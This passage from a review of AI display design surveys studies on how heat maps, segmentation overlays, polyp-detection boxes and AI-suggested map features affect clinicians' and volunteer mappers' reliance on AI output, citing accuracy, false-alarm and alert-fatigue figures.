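Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed Thai radiologists, who wanted heat maps they could switch on and off. Many preferred to form an opinion before seeing them. One compared using the AI to playing spot the difference, because she went back to look if it marked somewhere she had not considered. The AI developers in the same study worried more about effort. One pointed out that one extra click per task becomes 100 for a doctor who repeats the task 100 times. Another was happy with either side-by-side images or an easy way to switch between them, as long as the display did not interrupt the doctor's work.

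These preferences don't show that such displays reduce over-reliance. The interviews lasted 20 to 30 minutes and did not include a common display for participants to try. The radiologists described software they already used, and the developers described systems they had worked on.

People may also dislike a delay once they experience it. The veterinary radiologists who had to make a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI output called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the group that saw the output immediately, though this difference was not statistically significant. They also rated the AI significantly lower for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2), although measured times hardly differed.

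This does not necessarily contradict the interviews. A radiologist with a switch decides when to look at the AI output, while Fogliato and colleagues' participants had to finish a long form before seeing it.

### A bare circle on skin slides

Clinicians' preferences also shaped the viewer that Requa, Godard and colleagues describe in *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* (2022). It displays digital slides of skin tissue with results from Mihm, an AI program that looks for five types of skin growth. Mihm calculates a heat map of suspicious areas, but the viewer shows only a circle around the region behind the diagnosis. The designers left out the heat map on the advice of skin pathologists, to keep as much tissue as possible visible.

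A heat map could be especially confusing on these slides because laboratories stain them pink and purple, and pathologists use those colours to tell structures apart. A faint tint could pass for part of the tissue, unlike on a grey X-ray. A circle avoids this, though it doesn't show a growth's exact edges.

The circle stays hidden until the pathologist opens the AI menu. The menu also shows the type of growth and whether it reaches the edge of the removed tissue, so a pathologist who only wants to know where to look also sees the AI's diagnosis. Pathologists can open the menu before examining the slide. Requa and colleagues measured how accurately the AI identified growths, but not how the circle or the menu affected pathologists' decisions.

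The company also built a separate review screen for cases that already have a final diagnosis. Another pathologist compares that diagnosis with the AI's, decides which was more accurate, and notes whether the difference matters for the patient. This could reveal errors by either the pathologist or the AI without slowing down the original reading. But the two diagnoses are independent only if the original pathologist reached one before opening the AI menu.

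## Eye scans: when an overlay contradicts the AI's own diagnosis

The skin-slide viewer doesn't show the heat map that its program calculates. Some eye-scan software instead displays a detailed intermediate result along with the final diagnosis. The two can conflict, even though they come from the same AI.

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses near-infrared light to produce cross-sections of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye (Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*). The layers of the retina appear as grey bands, and doctors look for gaps, bulges and pockets of fluid. Segmentation software colours each region of a scan by the tissue or abnormality that a model assigns to it, whereas the colours in a heat map don't identify tissues or abnormalities.

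De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, described an AI system with two stages:

1. A segmentation model turns the scan into several possible maps of the tissue.
2. A classification model uses those maps to estimate how likely each diagnosis is and whether the patient needs a referral.

The tissue map is the intermediate result. Displaying it seems a natural way to explain the diagnosis.

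### Thirty optometrists and three displays

Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, tested this system with 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, none of whom had used it before. Each assessed 30 cases and chose the most likely diagnosis from ten options. For every case, they saw basic information about the patient, a colour photograph of the retina and an OCT scan of 128 slices. For ten cases they saw nothing else. For another ten they also saw the AI's diagnosis, as a bar chart of probabilities. For the remaining ten they also saw the bar chart and a coloured segmentation overlay for every slice.

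The researchers matched the three sets of cases for diagnosis and difficulty, and varied the order in which participants saw them. They deliberately included many cases where the AI was wrong or considered more than one diagnosis likely. In each of the two sets with AI, its diagnosis agreed in seven of the ten cases with the reference diagnosis, which an ophthalmologist had made after examining the patient in person.

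| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the reference | 242 of 300 (81%) | 224 of 300 (75%) | 204 of 300 (68%) |
| Right AI diagnoses accepted | – | 199 of 210 | 174 of 210 |
| Under-reliance | – | 5% | 17% |
| Wrong AI diagnoses accepted | – | 58 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Over-reliance | – | 64% | 59% |

The lower accuracy with AI is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a clinic, where it would make far fewer mistakes. The difference between the two AI displays is more surprising, because the AI was right equally often in both. With the overlay, participants accepted significantly fewer of the AI's correct diagnoses, but their answers did not change significantly when the AI was wrong. Yet they reported trusting the AI more with the overlay, and their confidence in their own diagnoses hardly changed.

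### A membrane on a normal scan

In one case with the overlay, the reference diagnosis and the AI's diagnosis were both "normal". But the overlay coloured some small areas dark blue, its code for an epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar-like tissue on the surface of the retina. Seven of the 30 participants diagnosed a membrane. In the matched cases, 28 participants answered "normal" without AI and 29 with the AI's diagnosis alone. The scan shown with only the diagnosis had very similar bright areas, but nothing on the screen marked them as a membrane.

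In another case, the AI correctly diagnosed the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. But the overlay coloured small pockets light blue to indicate fluid, which can be a sign of the wet form, where abnormal blood vessels leak. Eleven of the 30 participants diagnosed wet disease. In each of the two matched cases without an overlay, 29 correctly diagnosed dry disease.

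### Why the overlay and the diagnosis disagreed

The segmentation model was trained on thousands of slices annotated by people told to mark any trace of an abnormality, even a harmless one. The classification model was trained on diagnoses by experts, who normally diagnose a membrane only if it matters to the patient. The second model could therefore receive a map containing a trace of membrane and still correctly output "normal". Carmichael and colleagues called for a clear distinction between "detectable" and "clinically significant" disease.

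The overlay showed the first model's result but not how little weight the second model had given it. A trace of membrane was the same colour as a serious one, so a faint bright line that a reader might otherwise dismiss looked like a named finding. Colour also attracts attention, as it does on chest X-rays, and can mislead in this way even when it hides none of the scan. The overlay was an average of five possible maps, and the averaging may have hidden disagreement between them.

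This explanation fits the answers, but the researchers could not watch the participants or ask for their reasons, because the experiment was online. Each case also appeared with only one display, so differences between the matched scans could account for some of the effect. A better test would show the same scans to some people with an overlay and to others without one.

### Independent judgement or a new source of error

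With the overlay, participants accepted five fewer wrong diagnoses but 25 fewer right ones, so the lower agreement came mainly from rejecting right diagnoses.

In the two cases above, the participants who saw a membrane or wet disease probably rejected the AI's diagnosis because they believed its overlay. Almost everyone reached the reference diagnosis on the matched scans without AI. An experiment that compares participants' answers only with the AI's diagnosis would count the rejections as under-reliance, although these participants may have relied too much on the overlay.

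But some of these answers may not have been errors. Carmichael and colleagues considered both "normal" and "epiretinal membrane" acceptable for an eye with a trace of membrane, and thought a specialist might conceivably diagnose wet disease in the other case. If both alternative diagnoses count as acceptable, participants gave 222 acceptable answers out of 300 with the overlay and 224 without it. The evidence that the overlay made people less accurate therefore depends heavily on two debatable cases, though there is better evidence that it changed their minds.

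A harmless trace of membrane needs no treatment, so the main harm from diagnosing it is probably an unnecessary appointment. Mistaking dry disease for wet could lead to an urgent referral for injections the patient doesn't need. But if the fluid did indicate wet disease, the overlay would have helped the optometrist catch a dangerous mistake by the classification model. Hiding every intermediate result that conflicts with the diagnosis would remove that check.

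### Marks that agree with the diagnosis

Explanatory marks don't always lead people to reject correct diagnoses. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina's blood vessels. The model scores small patches of each photograph for signs of disease and averages the scores to reach a diagnosis. Boxes mark the highest-scoring patches, so they show evidence that contributed directly to the diagnosis.

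Six ophthalmologists, including three of the study's authors, judged 61% of photographs correctly without AI, 76% with the AI's diagnosis and 79% with the diagnosis and boxes. On healthy eyes, they were right 84% of the time with the diagnosis alone and 82% with both, so the boxes did not noticeably increase false alarms. The boxes also cut the average time per image from 15.9 to 11.7 seconds.

When this AI wrongly diagnosed retinopathy, its boxes still often marked real damage that was too slight to justify the diagnosis. But the boxes agreed with the diagnosis, so the ophthalmologists did not have to choose between them.

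Segmentation may also have little effect when no AI diagnosis accompanies it. In *Impact of AI-enhanced three-dimensional OCT scans on disease activity assessment*, Kortuem, Zarranz-Ventura and colleagues (2026) added segmentation to scans of patients already being treated for wet macular degeneration. It made no measurable difference to whether reviewers detected active disease. Agreement between reviewers was similarly low with and without it (0.42 and 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

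Setting a minimum size for abnormalities can make an overlay more consistent with the diagnosis. The AI in *Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring* (2025) measures fluid on successive OCT scans, and reports active disease only if the volume has grown by more than 0.001 cubic millimetres within the retina or 0.002 beneath it. A display could draw changes too small to meet these thresholds in grey, or label them "below threshold". The reader could still see them, and would know that they had not affected the AI's answer. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would have prevented the optometrists' mistakes.

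### Co-Annotator: a heat map with a switch

*Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to help trainee ophthalmologists recognise wet macular degeneration. The system adds a semi-transparent heat map to an OCT scan, and the trainee can right-click to turn the heat map on or off. The heat map comes from a model trained partly on the eye movements of retina specialists, so it highlights areas where a specialist would probably look. A separate model drafts a list of abnormalities in a comment box for the trainee to edit.

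In the first experiment, ten trainees used the heat map alone and four used the text alone, with some doing both. In the second, eight trainees at two institutions used the heat map and text together. They read 15 eyes without help and then 15 with it, deciding whether each eye was normal or had wet disease. The table shows the averages before and during help:

| | Heat map alone | Text alone | Both together |
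|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 92.7% → 88.7% | 83.3% → 91.7% | 83.3% → 93.3% |
| Confidence (1 to 4) | 3.17 → 3.14 | 2.67 → 2.83 | 3.03 → 3.05 |
| Effort (1 to 4) | not reported | 2.33 → 2.27 | 2.11 → 1.91 |
| Time to final diagnosis | 10.0 → 10.8 s | 14.2 → 17.4 s | 10.8 → 13.3 s |
| Total time per eye | 20.0 → 18.9 s | 32.5 → 30.1 s | 26.0 → 22.1 s |

Of these changes, only the reduction in effort with both aids was statistically significant. Trainees also made significantly more correct diagnoses per minute with both aids, an increase of 40%. They did not reach each diagnosis faster, but they saved time on writing because editing the comment took 2.4 seconds instead of 7.2.

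The software logged every interaction, but Li and colleagues do not report how often trainees used the switch. They say that trainees generally formed an impression from the bare scan, then turned on the heat map to check it. One trainee in the second experiment found the overlay already on when the scan appeared, and wanted to "click off the overlay and see the raw OCT image first". The switch let that trainee remove the overlay, but only after it had already been shown with the scan.

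Without the heat map, trainees in the first experiment read scans 28% faster than at the start. Li and colleagues suggested that the trainees had learned where to look, but acknowledged that practice could also explain the improvement. The eye-tracking data fit practice better, because the trainees' gaze moved slightly further from the areas the model highlighted, both during and after the session with the heat map.

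The results do not separate correct AI output from incorrect output, so they can't show whether the switch reduced over-reliance. In the second experiment, trainees kept 85.5% of the abnormalities in the draft text, but the researchers don't report how many of those were correct. When they tested the text model on 58 other samples, only a third of its mentions of one common sign, a detachment beneath the retina, were correct.

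The heat map and text can also contradict each other, because they come from separate models. One trainee reported feeling more confident when the text mentioned fluid and the heat map highlighted a spot. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the heat map doesn't identify what is at the spot and both models learned partly from the same group of specialists.

Trainees said the two aids helped them notice secondary findings, including epiretinal membranes. In the optometrists' experiment, a similar observation counted as an error, partly because participants had to choose a single diagnosis. Co-Annotator's comment box let trainees record a membrane without changing their answer about wet disease. A separate place for secondary findings might therefore reduce the harm from an overlay that marks everything it detects.

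### Plans for a sparser overlay

Several trainees found the heat map too cluttered, and one asked for "2 or 3 main points of interest". Li and colleagues plan to replace it with a few precise spots, each with a label and a confidence score, on an image that starts out clean. Clicking a finding in the text would highlight only the matching part of the scan, so a trainee could check one claim at a time. The researchers also want to mark all automatically generated content and require trainees to confirm each finding before it enters the patient's notes. They have drawn a mock-up of the linked findings but have not tested it. They also plan to compare giving trainees guidance from the start with giving it after they have first looked at the scan unaided.

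A sparser overlay would leave more of the scan clear, but it might not prevent the optometrists' mistake, because the coloured areas that led seven of them to diagnose a membrane were already small. A confidence score might not help either. The AI could assign 95% confidence to a membrane being present and the same confidence to it not mattering, so the label would need to state both conclusions.

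## Colonoscopy: boxes on live video

A doctor performing a colonoscopy works from live video, so she has no fixed picture to go back to, unlike the trainees reading eye scans, who could turn off a heat map and look at the same picture again. She pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while searching the bowel wall on a monitor for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. A CAD program analyses the same video and draws a box around each suspected polyp, sometimes for only a fraction of a second.

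Van Berkel, Opie and colleagues (2022), in *Initial Responses to False Positives in AI-Supported Continuous Interactions*, contrast live video with still images, which a person and a program analyze in turn. During a colonoscopy, AI output can appear at any moment and may cover what the doctor is looking at or pull her attention away from it. A second-reader display would make her examine every stretch of bowel twice during the procedure. In practice, the display is therefore concurrent, and nobody records what she would have found alone.

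### Where the signal can go

*Toward a Human-Centered AI-assisted Colonoscopy System in Australia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the displays that commercial systems offer. GI Genius and AI4GI draw boxes. EndoBRAIN plays a sound and highlights the corners of the picture in yellow. CAD EYE offers a box, a signal on the border of the picture and a separate position map. In many trials, the boxes appeared on a second monitor.

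| Signal | What it tells the doctor | Effect on the view of the tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Box or circle around the polyp | Exact location | Hides a thin line of tissue, possibly at the polyp's edge |
| Corner marks and sound | Something suspicious is in view | Leaves nearly all the tissue clear, but she must search for the polyp |
| Border signal | Rough direction | Leaves the tissue clear |
| Position map beside the video | Location on a small diagram | Leaves the tissue clear, but she must look away from it |
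| Boxes on a second monitor | Exact location | Leaves the main picture clear, but she must look away from it |

Looking away is riskier during a colonoscopy than when reading an X-ray, because a polyp may have moved out of view by the time the doctor looks back.

There is little evidence on which signal works best, and most of it concerns preferences. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians compared seven markers and liked a wide blue circle best. *Medical needs related to the endoscopic technology and colonoscopy* reports a survey in which 72.7% of doctors wanted the program to highlight the polyp on the image and 43.4% wanted the signal elsewhere on the screen, so some must have chosen both. In their 2022 editorial, *Fine-tuning the artificial intelligence experience in endoscopy*, Siau and Berzin listed the best design for visual and sound alerts as an open question. No published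 trial appears to have randomly assigned doctors to different box designs, or to one monitor or two, and compared what the doctors found.

### The single-monitor trial

*The single-monitor trial* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 790 patients at a Chinese hospital to colonoscopy with or without a program that drew a hollow blue box on the main monitor and played a sound. Liu and colleagues were concerned that a doctor watching two screens would tire sooner and miss polyps that appear briefly, but the trial did not compare one monitor with two.

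The software showed the video without waiting for the analysis and drew each box on a later frame. Analysis took about 20 milliseconds and drawing took 6. At 30 frames per second, a frame lasts 33 milliseconds, so the delay was too short to notice.

The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are a common type of polyp that can become cancerous.

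| | No program | Program on the main monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 20.9% | 29.0% |
| Polyps found | 204 | 421 |
| Adenomas found | 116 | 188 |
| Adenomas over 10 mm | 6 | 5 |
| Doctor's fatigue (0 to 10) | 3.28 | 3.40 |

The program significantly raised the detection rate, and the difference in fatigue was not significant. But most of the extra polyps were small, and 135 of the 217 were hyperplastic or inflammatory, types that usually pose less risk than adenomas. The boxes correctly marked these as polyps, but finding them probably benefited patients less than finding adenomas.

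Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, doubted the fatigue result because the doctors knew when the program was on and the program's proponents had reported the result. The doctors also rated each procedure separately, which is a poor way to detect tiredness that builds up over a day.

No doctor gave an unaided first judgement, so Liu and colleagues asked an assistant to note whenever the doctor said the program had detected a polyp first. This happened for 165 of the 421 polyps, and 78 of those were at the edge of the picture. The doctor might have noticed some of them a moment later, so the program did not necessarily prevent 165 misses. Doctors may also have been reluctant to admit that the program was first.

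Later trials have not always found a benefit. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a 2024 trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, found a detection rate of 38.4% with a program and 37.7% without one.

### Counting the false boxes

Liu and colleagues reported 29 false detections in 393 colonoscopies, or 0.07 per patient. They counted a false detection only if the program tracked the same spot continuously and the doctor judged that it was not a polyp. Studies that count every false box, however brief, find far more. According to Medtronic, which makes the GI Genius system, one such study found 1,092 false positives in 40 videos from a trial of the system, or about 27 per colonoscopy.

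Hsieh and colleagues report that false boxes in this analysis outnumbered true ones by about 25 to 1, and that 91% of the false boxes lasted less than half a second. Most false boxes come from folds in the bowel wall, stool, debris and bubbles. The ratio is much lower than the 250 or more false prompts per cancer in early mammography software, but a radiologist could inspect those prompts at her own pace.

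Doctors immediately dismissed 94% of the false boxes in the GI Genius videos, and examining the rest took only about 1% of the time spent withdrawing the camera. But examinations with more false boxes tended to last longer, which Hsieh and colleagues took as a sign that the boxes might matter. Longer examinations could also cause more false boxes, because they give the program more video in which to make mistakes.

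Developers can reduce false boxes by raising the minimum confidence at which the program draws one. In one system that Hsieh and colleagues describe, raising this minimum from 10% to 30% cut the share of polyp-free frames with a box from 7.8% to 2.7%. In seven minutes of healthy bowel, that would reduce the time a false box is on screen from about 33 seconds to 11. But the share of polyps detected also fell, from 94% to 88%.

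Another option is to suppress boxes that last less than about a second. This would remove most false boxes but delay the true ones, and it could hide the polyps that doctors most need help finding. Hsieh and colleagues cite a video analysis in which the polyps that doctors missed had been in view for less time than those they found.

It may be safer to hide boxes while the doctor is removing a polyp. Siau and Berzin describe software that recognises surgical instruments in the picture and blocks boxes while they are visible. This cut potentially disruptive alerts by 95.6%. They warned that boxes might blink on and off if the software repeatedly failed to detect the instrument. Doctors can also turn the program off with a button.

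### Where doctors look

In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tracked the gaze of 10 novices and 11 experienced participants as they watched 29 short colonoscopy videos. Each participant watched the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with boxes drawn by the detection program GI Genius and once without. Seventeen videos contained a polyp, and the other 12 were chosen because the program drew only false boxes on them. There was no sound. The table shows medians.

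| | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps found (of 17) | 16 | 16 |
| Time to report a polyp | 2.97 s | 2.90 s |
| Times normal tissue was mistaken for a polyp | 4 | 6 |
| Distance the eyes travelled, all videos | 249 cm | 233 cm |
| Distance the eyes travelled, videos without polyps | 369 cm | 330 cm |

The program typically detected a polyp after 1.16 seconds, but the boxes did not make people significantly faster, which may be because they spent the time they saved on checking the box. Checking did not always work, since people mistook normal tissue for a polyp significantly more often with boxes. They did not find more polyps with boxes either, but they already found almost all of them without boxes.

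Participants looked at false boxes for only about 44% of the time they were on screen, and for 25% when the boxes lasted less than a second. Troya and colleagues suggested that the shorter eye movements meant people were waiting for a box to appear, and so might miss a polyp the program had not marked.

Less eye movement is not necessarily a bad sign. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* (Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues, 2025) analysed 158 real colonoscopies and found that doctors' eyes moved more slowly, and spent more time on the bottom edge of the screen, in the examinations where they found adenomas. In a later trial, software that guided doctors' gaze towards the edges raised the detection rate from 39.2% to 53.3%, according to AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*. Where doctors look may therefore matter more than how far their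 eyes move. A box at the edge could help detection, while repeated false boxes near the centre could harm it.

Participants in the gaze experiment could not steer the camera. Van Berkel and colleagues came closer to real practice by giving 21 endoscopists, the clinicians who perform colonoscopies, a videogame controller to move forwards and backwards through 14 recordings. A circle marked a polyp in six recordings and something harmless in the other eight. Participants took longer to decide when their answer was wrong, but they moved through the video in similar ways whether or not the circle marked a polyp. Every recording had a circle, so the experiment could not show how they would have searched without one.

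Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center have completed an eye-tracking study of the effect of an AI polyp-detection program during real colonoscopies on 52 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection*. They do not appear to have published the results.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a 2026 trial, addresses a related worry, that doctors who get used to boxes will search less well without them. Inexperienced doctors showed no sign of this. They found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had the program, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it, so the program seems to have helped them while it was on.

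### Detection later in the day

People who receive many alerts, most of them false, may stop responding to the true ones. This alert fatigue could make a program less useful as the working day goes on. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, looked for it in 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, 880 with a program and 820 without.

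| Adenoma detection rate | First three procedures of the day | Later procedures |
|---|---|---|
| With the program | 49.9% (45.5–54.3) | 39.9% (33.8–46.3) |
| Without the program | 39.4% (35.1–43.8) | 40.9% (32.9–49.5) |

The program was associated with adenomas being detected in about ten more patients per 100 early in the day, but with no improvement later. Ordinary tiredness should also have lowered detection without the program, but the detection rate without it held steady, so alert fatigue is a plausible explanation.

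Huang and colleagues analysed existing records and did not randomly assign patients to a time of day, so the pattern does not prove that fatigue was the cause. Later patients may have differed in age, risk or how well they had cleaned their bowels, and doctors with long lists may differ from those with short ones. Such differences could produce the same pattern if they affected the two groups unequally. The researchers allowed for the time doctors spent withdrawing the camera, but that is only one possible difference. They also inferred fatigue from the detection rate rather than from how doctors responded to individual boxes. The figures therefore cannot distinguish a doctor who ignored true boxes in the afternoon from one whose afternoon patients had fewer adenomas.

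Chance could also explain the result. Detection fell by 10 percentage points with the program and rose by 1.5 without it, a gap of 11.5 points. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives this gap a 95% range of about −1 to 24 points, which just includes no difference between the groups.

A study in Wuhan found almost the opposite. Unaided doctors found significantly fewer adenomas in late sessions than in early ones, and AI reduced the decline (Walter, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Helps Detect Adenoma Regardless of Time of Colonoscopy*). A program might offset tiredness in one hospital and add to it in another, depending on the workload and the number of false boxes. Researchers could test this by randomly switching the program on or off for whole days and recording whether doctors look at each box and steer towards it.

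### The same box for a guess and a near-certainty

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists* that part of the problem is how the boxes look. Doctors often notice something odd from a distance, steer closer and find only a fold, which they don't consider an error. But a program draws the same box around a distant patch that merely deserves a closer look as it does around an obvious polyp. When the patch turns out to be harmless, the doctor counts the box as a false alarm and may trust the next one less.

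Lei and colleagues compared what seven experienced endoscopists and a program marked as possible polyps in 464 still images, half of which showed a polyp. The endoscopists marked polyps they were sure of in red and less certain ones in blue. The program used a single kind of box for anything that scored at least 0.3.

| | Polyps marked | Polyp-free images with a false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, red marks only | 74.6% | 1.5% |
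| Doctors, red and blue marks | 87.6% | 14.6% |
| Program | 90.1% | 13.4% |

With the blue marks included, doctors raised about as many false alarms as the program. Each doctor used blue to mark about 30 more polyps, but also put false marks on about 30 more images, so the blue marks were worth checking but much less reliable than the red ones. Viewers could tell the two apart by colour, but the program's boxes made no such distinction. In a real colonoscopy, where most of the video shows no polyp, a much smaller share of weak suspicions would be right.

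Lei and colleagues proposed that programs vary the colour or shape of the box to separate definite polyps from uncertain findings, but did not test such a display. In mammography, where higher scores produced larger prompts, larger prompts were associated with more recalls, though the tissue itself may have been the reason. A less prominent box for weak suspicions might distract doctors less, but might also lead them to ignore the small, flat polyps they are most likely to miss on their own. Unlike a mammogram, live video is analysed frame by frame, so a box whose score hovered near the boundary between the two categories could keep changing colour while the doctor steered towards it.

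## Road mapping: AI suggestions in their own colour until accepted

A volunteer who draws roads from satellite photographs can study an AI suggestion for as long as she likes, unlike a doctor watching live video, who may have only seconds to judge a box before the tissue moves out of view. But if the volunteer accepts the suggestion, the road becomes part of a public map, where other people can't see that an AI suggested it.

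That map is OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that anyone can edit. Aid organisations rely on it after disasters, and Meta uses it in its apps. Many volunteers trace roads with iD, an editor that runs in a web browser. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, released an extended version of iD called Rapid, which suggests roads and buildings that AI has found in satellite photographs. Facebook's *AI is supercharging the creation of maps around the world* reported that company staff had used these predictions to map more than 300,000 miles of road in Thailand in 18 months. A Facebook researcher estimated that the work would have taken another three to five years without AI.

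Rapid still works and was online in November 2026, but nobody appears to maintain it. According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Rapid*, its main developer announced in January 2025 that Meta was laying him off, and the code has not changed since version 2.5.7 came out on April 15, 2026. Meta then cut about 8,000 jobs in May, following a plan reported in *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026). When someone asked on the project's page whether Rapid still had any staff, Meta gave no official answer.

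### One road from prediction to upload

Before a mapper opens the editor, a neural network estimates how likely each pixel of a satellite photograph is to be part of a road. Software turns the likely pixels into lines, discards any that duplicate roads already on the map, and joins the rest to the existing network. The mapper then does the following:

1. She opens an area and sees the satellite photograph with existing roads in white and suggested roads in magenta.
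2. She clicks a magenta line to select it and compares it with the photograph. She can switch off the whole AI layer to see the photograph without it.
3. She clicks "Use This Feature" to add the road to her draft, or "Remove This Feature" to make the suggestion disappear. She can also leave it alone.
4. She corrects the accepted road's shape and connections and sets its type, such as a residential street.
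5. She deals with any warnings from the editor's automatic checks, for example that a road crosses a river without a bridge.
6. She uploads her draft. Suggestions that she did not accept never reach OpenStreetMap.

### What the design protects and what it leaves to the mapper

Few natural features are magenta, so a mapper is unlikely to mistake a suggestion for part of the photograph. The lines are thin and leave most of the scene visible, but a line along a narrow track covers the track she has to check. Bastani, He and colleagues (2018) had the same problem with MAiD, a similar editor described in *Machine-Assisted Map Editing*. MAiD highlights suggested roads in see-through yellow, but people still sometimes had trouble checking a road's position underneath. The researchers added a key that hides the overlay while the mapper holds it down.

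Accepting roads one at a time makes it harder to approve a whole district without looking. Rapid also limits how many suggestions a mapper can add, though a hidden "poweruser" setting removes the limit. A related plugin for JOSM, another OpenStreetMap editor, has a limit too, and a user commenting on JOSM's website thought it was meant to prevent blanket approval without review. However, a click to accept a road doesn't prove that the mapper compared it with the photograph.

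The mapper needs to check the AI's suggested lines before accepting them, because some aren't roads. Facebook AI's *Mapping roads through deep learning and weakly supervised training* (2019) lists dry riverbeds, narrow beaches and canals among the features the model traced by mistake. The model also missed roads and junctions that an expert would find obvious. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Facebook AI-Assisted Road Tracing* adds that the software estimates a road's type from neighbouring roads, and sometimes joins roads that don't meet or separates roads that do.

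The model's raw output does distinguish strong evidence from weak, in an image that Facebook describes as showing high confidence in bright magenta and low confidence as transparent. Facebook doesn't mention any such grading when it describes the lines in the editor, so a mapper would see a doubtful riverbed and an obvious highway in the same magenta, much as doctors see the same box around a vague patch and a clear polyp.

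The photograph beneath a suggestion may also differ from the one the model analysed. According to the wiki, the supplier constantly updates its satellite images, while Facebook reran its predictions only occasionally. A magenta line across an empty field could be an error or mark a road that has since disappeared.

Even the right photograph is sometimes not enough to identify a road. Facebook's mappers could not identify a flooded strip in Indonesia as a road until local experts told them it was the main route for all the surrounding settlements. Residents travel along it by boat when it floods.

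### Effects on speed and quality

An early version of MAiD suggested every missing road in an area and saved people no time. Most suggestions were short, straight roads that take only a few clicks to draw, and people had to examine the photograph whether they drew a road themselves or checked the AI's line. Bastani and colleagues therefore focused on long roads, which can take 15 to 30 clicks to trace by hand. For areas where the main roads were already on the map, they added a "teleport" button that jumps to the next group of unmapped roads.

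They tested the long-road suggestions in Indonesia and the button in rural Washington state, with ten volunteers in each test. Each volunteer worked with and without AI suggestions, for four minutes in each condition in Indonesia and three in Washington.

| | By hand | With AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia: houses within 1,000 feet of a mapped road | 17% | 29% |
| Indonesia: average distance from the true road | 5.0 m | 4.1 m |
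| Washington: length of road added | 25 km | 88 km |
| Washington: average distance from the true road | 7.0 m | 5.3 m |

Most of the gain in Washington came from the button, which saved people from searching for gaps. The button can't take anyone to a road the AI missed. The largest position error with suggestions averaged 20 metres in Indonesia and 39 in Washington, so people probably accepted few lines that were far from any real road. But Bastani and colleagues don't report how many false roads the AI suggested, so we don't know whether people relied on the suggestions too much.

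The main experiments with Rapid used buildings rather than roads. Nesta's *Experiments in collective intelligence design 2.0* describes one by the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), a charity that organises mapping for disaster relief. HOT randomly assigned 24 beginners and 48 experienced mappers to use iD or Rapid, and they spent an hour mapping buildings in San Francisco or rural Uganda. Beginners produced 82% more data with Rapid, at about the same quality. They therefore also produced more poor data in total, which meant more work for the volunteers who check it.

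Accounts conflict on how Rapid affected experienced mappers. Nesta, which helped pay for the experiment, reports that Rapid made them slower and less accurate. According to HOT's own summary, posted by bo_hot (2021), they slowed down at first, then became more efficient, with no loss of quality. The experiment may have had too few participants to settle the question. Only 72 people took part, although bo_hot had hoped for more than 50 in each of four groups in the call for volunteers.

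HOT also suggested that experienced mappers are less tempted to accept poor suggestions to save time, but neither account includes figures on how often mappers accepted wrong ones. A mapper who commented on the summary described feeling forced to map whatever the AI had found instead of choosing what to map.

In a larger test in June 2022, Fila and Štampach had 38 people map buildings in iD and 45 in Rapid for about an hour. Two checkers then judged each building's shape, size and position. Their poster, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Humanitarian Mapping*, gives totals that work out as follows:

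| | iD | Rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct buildings per person | 10 | 131 |
| Incorrect buildings per person | 15 | 23 |
| Share correct | 40% | 85% |

People with Rapid did far better on average, but each of them left about eight more faulty buildings on the map. The totals include both AI-outlined and hand-drawn buildings, so they don't show how many faults were AI errors that someone had accepted. Fila and Štampach called the results indicative because the test had several shortcomings, including unequal group sizes.

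AI suggestions do not always help. *User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr* (2025) compared HOT's own AI tool, fAIr, with drawing buildings by hand in JOSM. Each of the 26 participants used both for 45 minutes.

| | By hand in JOSM | With fAIr |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners: buildings per minute | 2.89 | 2.08 |
| Beginners: share correct | 79% | 80% |
| Experienced mappers: buildings per minute | 5.69 | 1.84 |
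| Experienced mappers: share correct | 93% | 75% |

The AI often merged neighbouring buildings into one outline, and fAIr did not let people map complex buildings properly, while JOSM has special tools for drawing buildings. Experienced mappers may have overlooked the bad outlines, or they may have noticed them but lacked a way to correct them. In the second case, a clearer overlay would not have helped.

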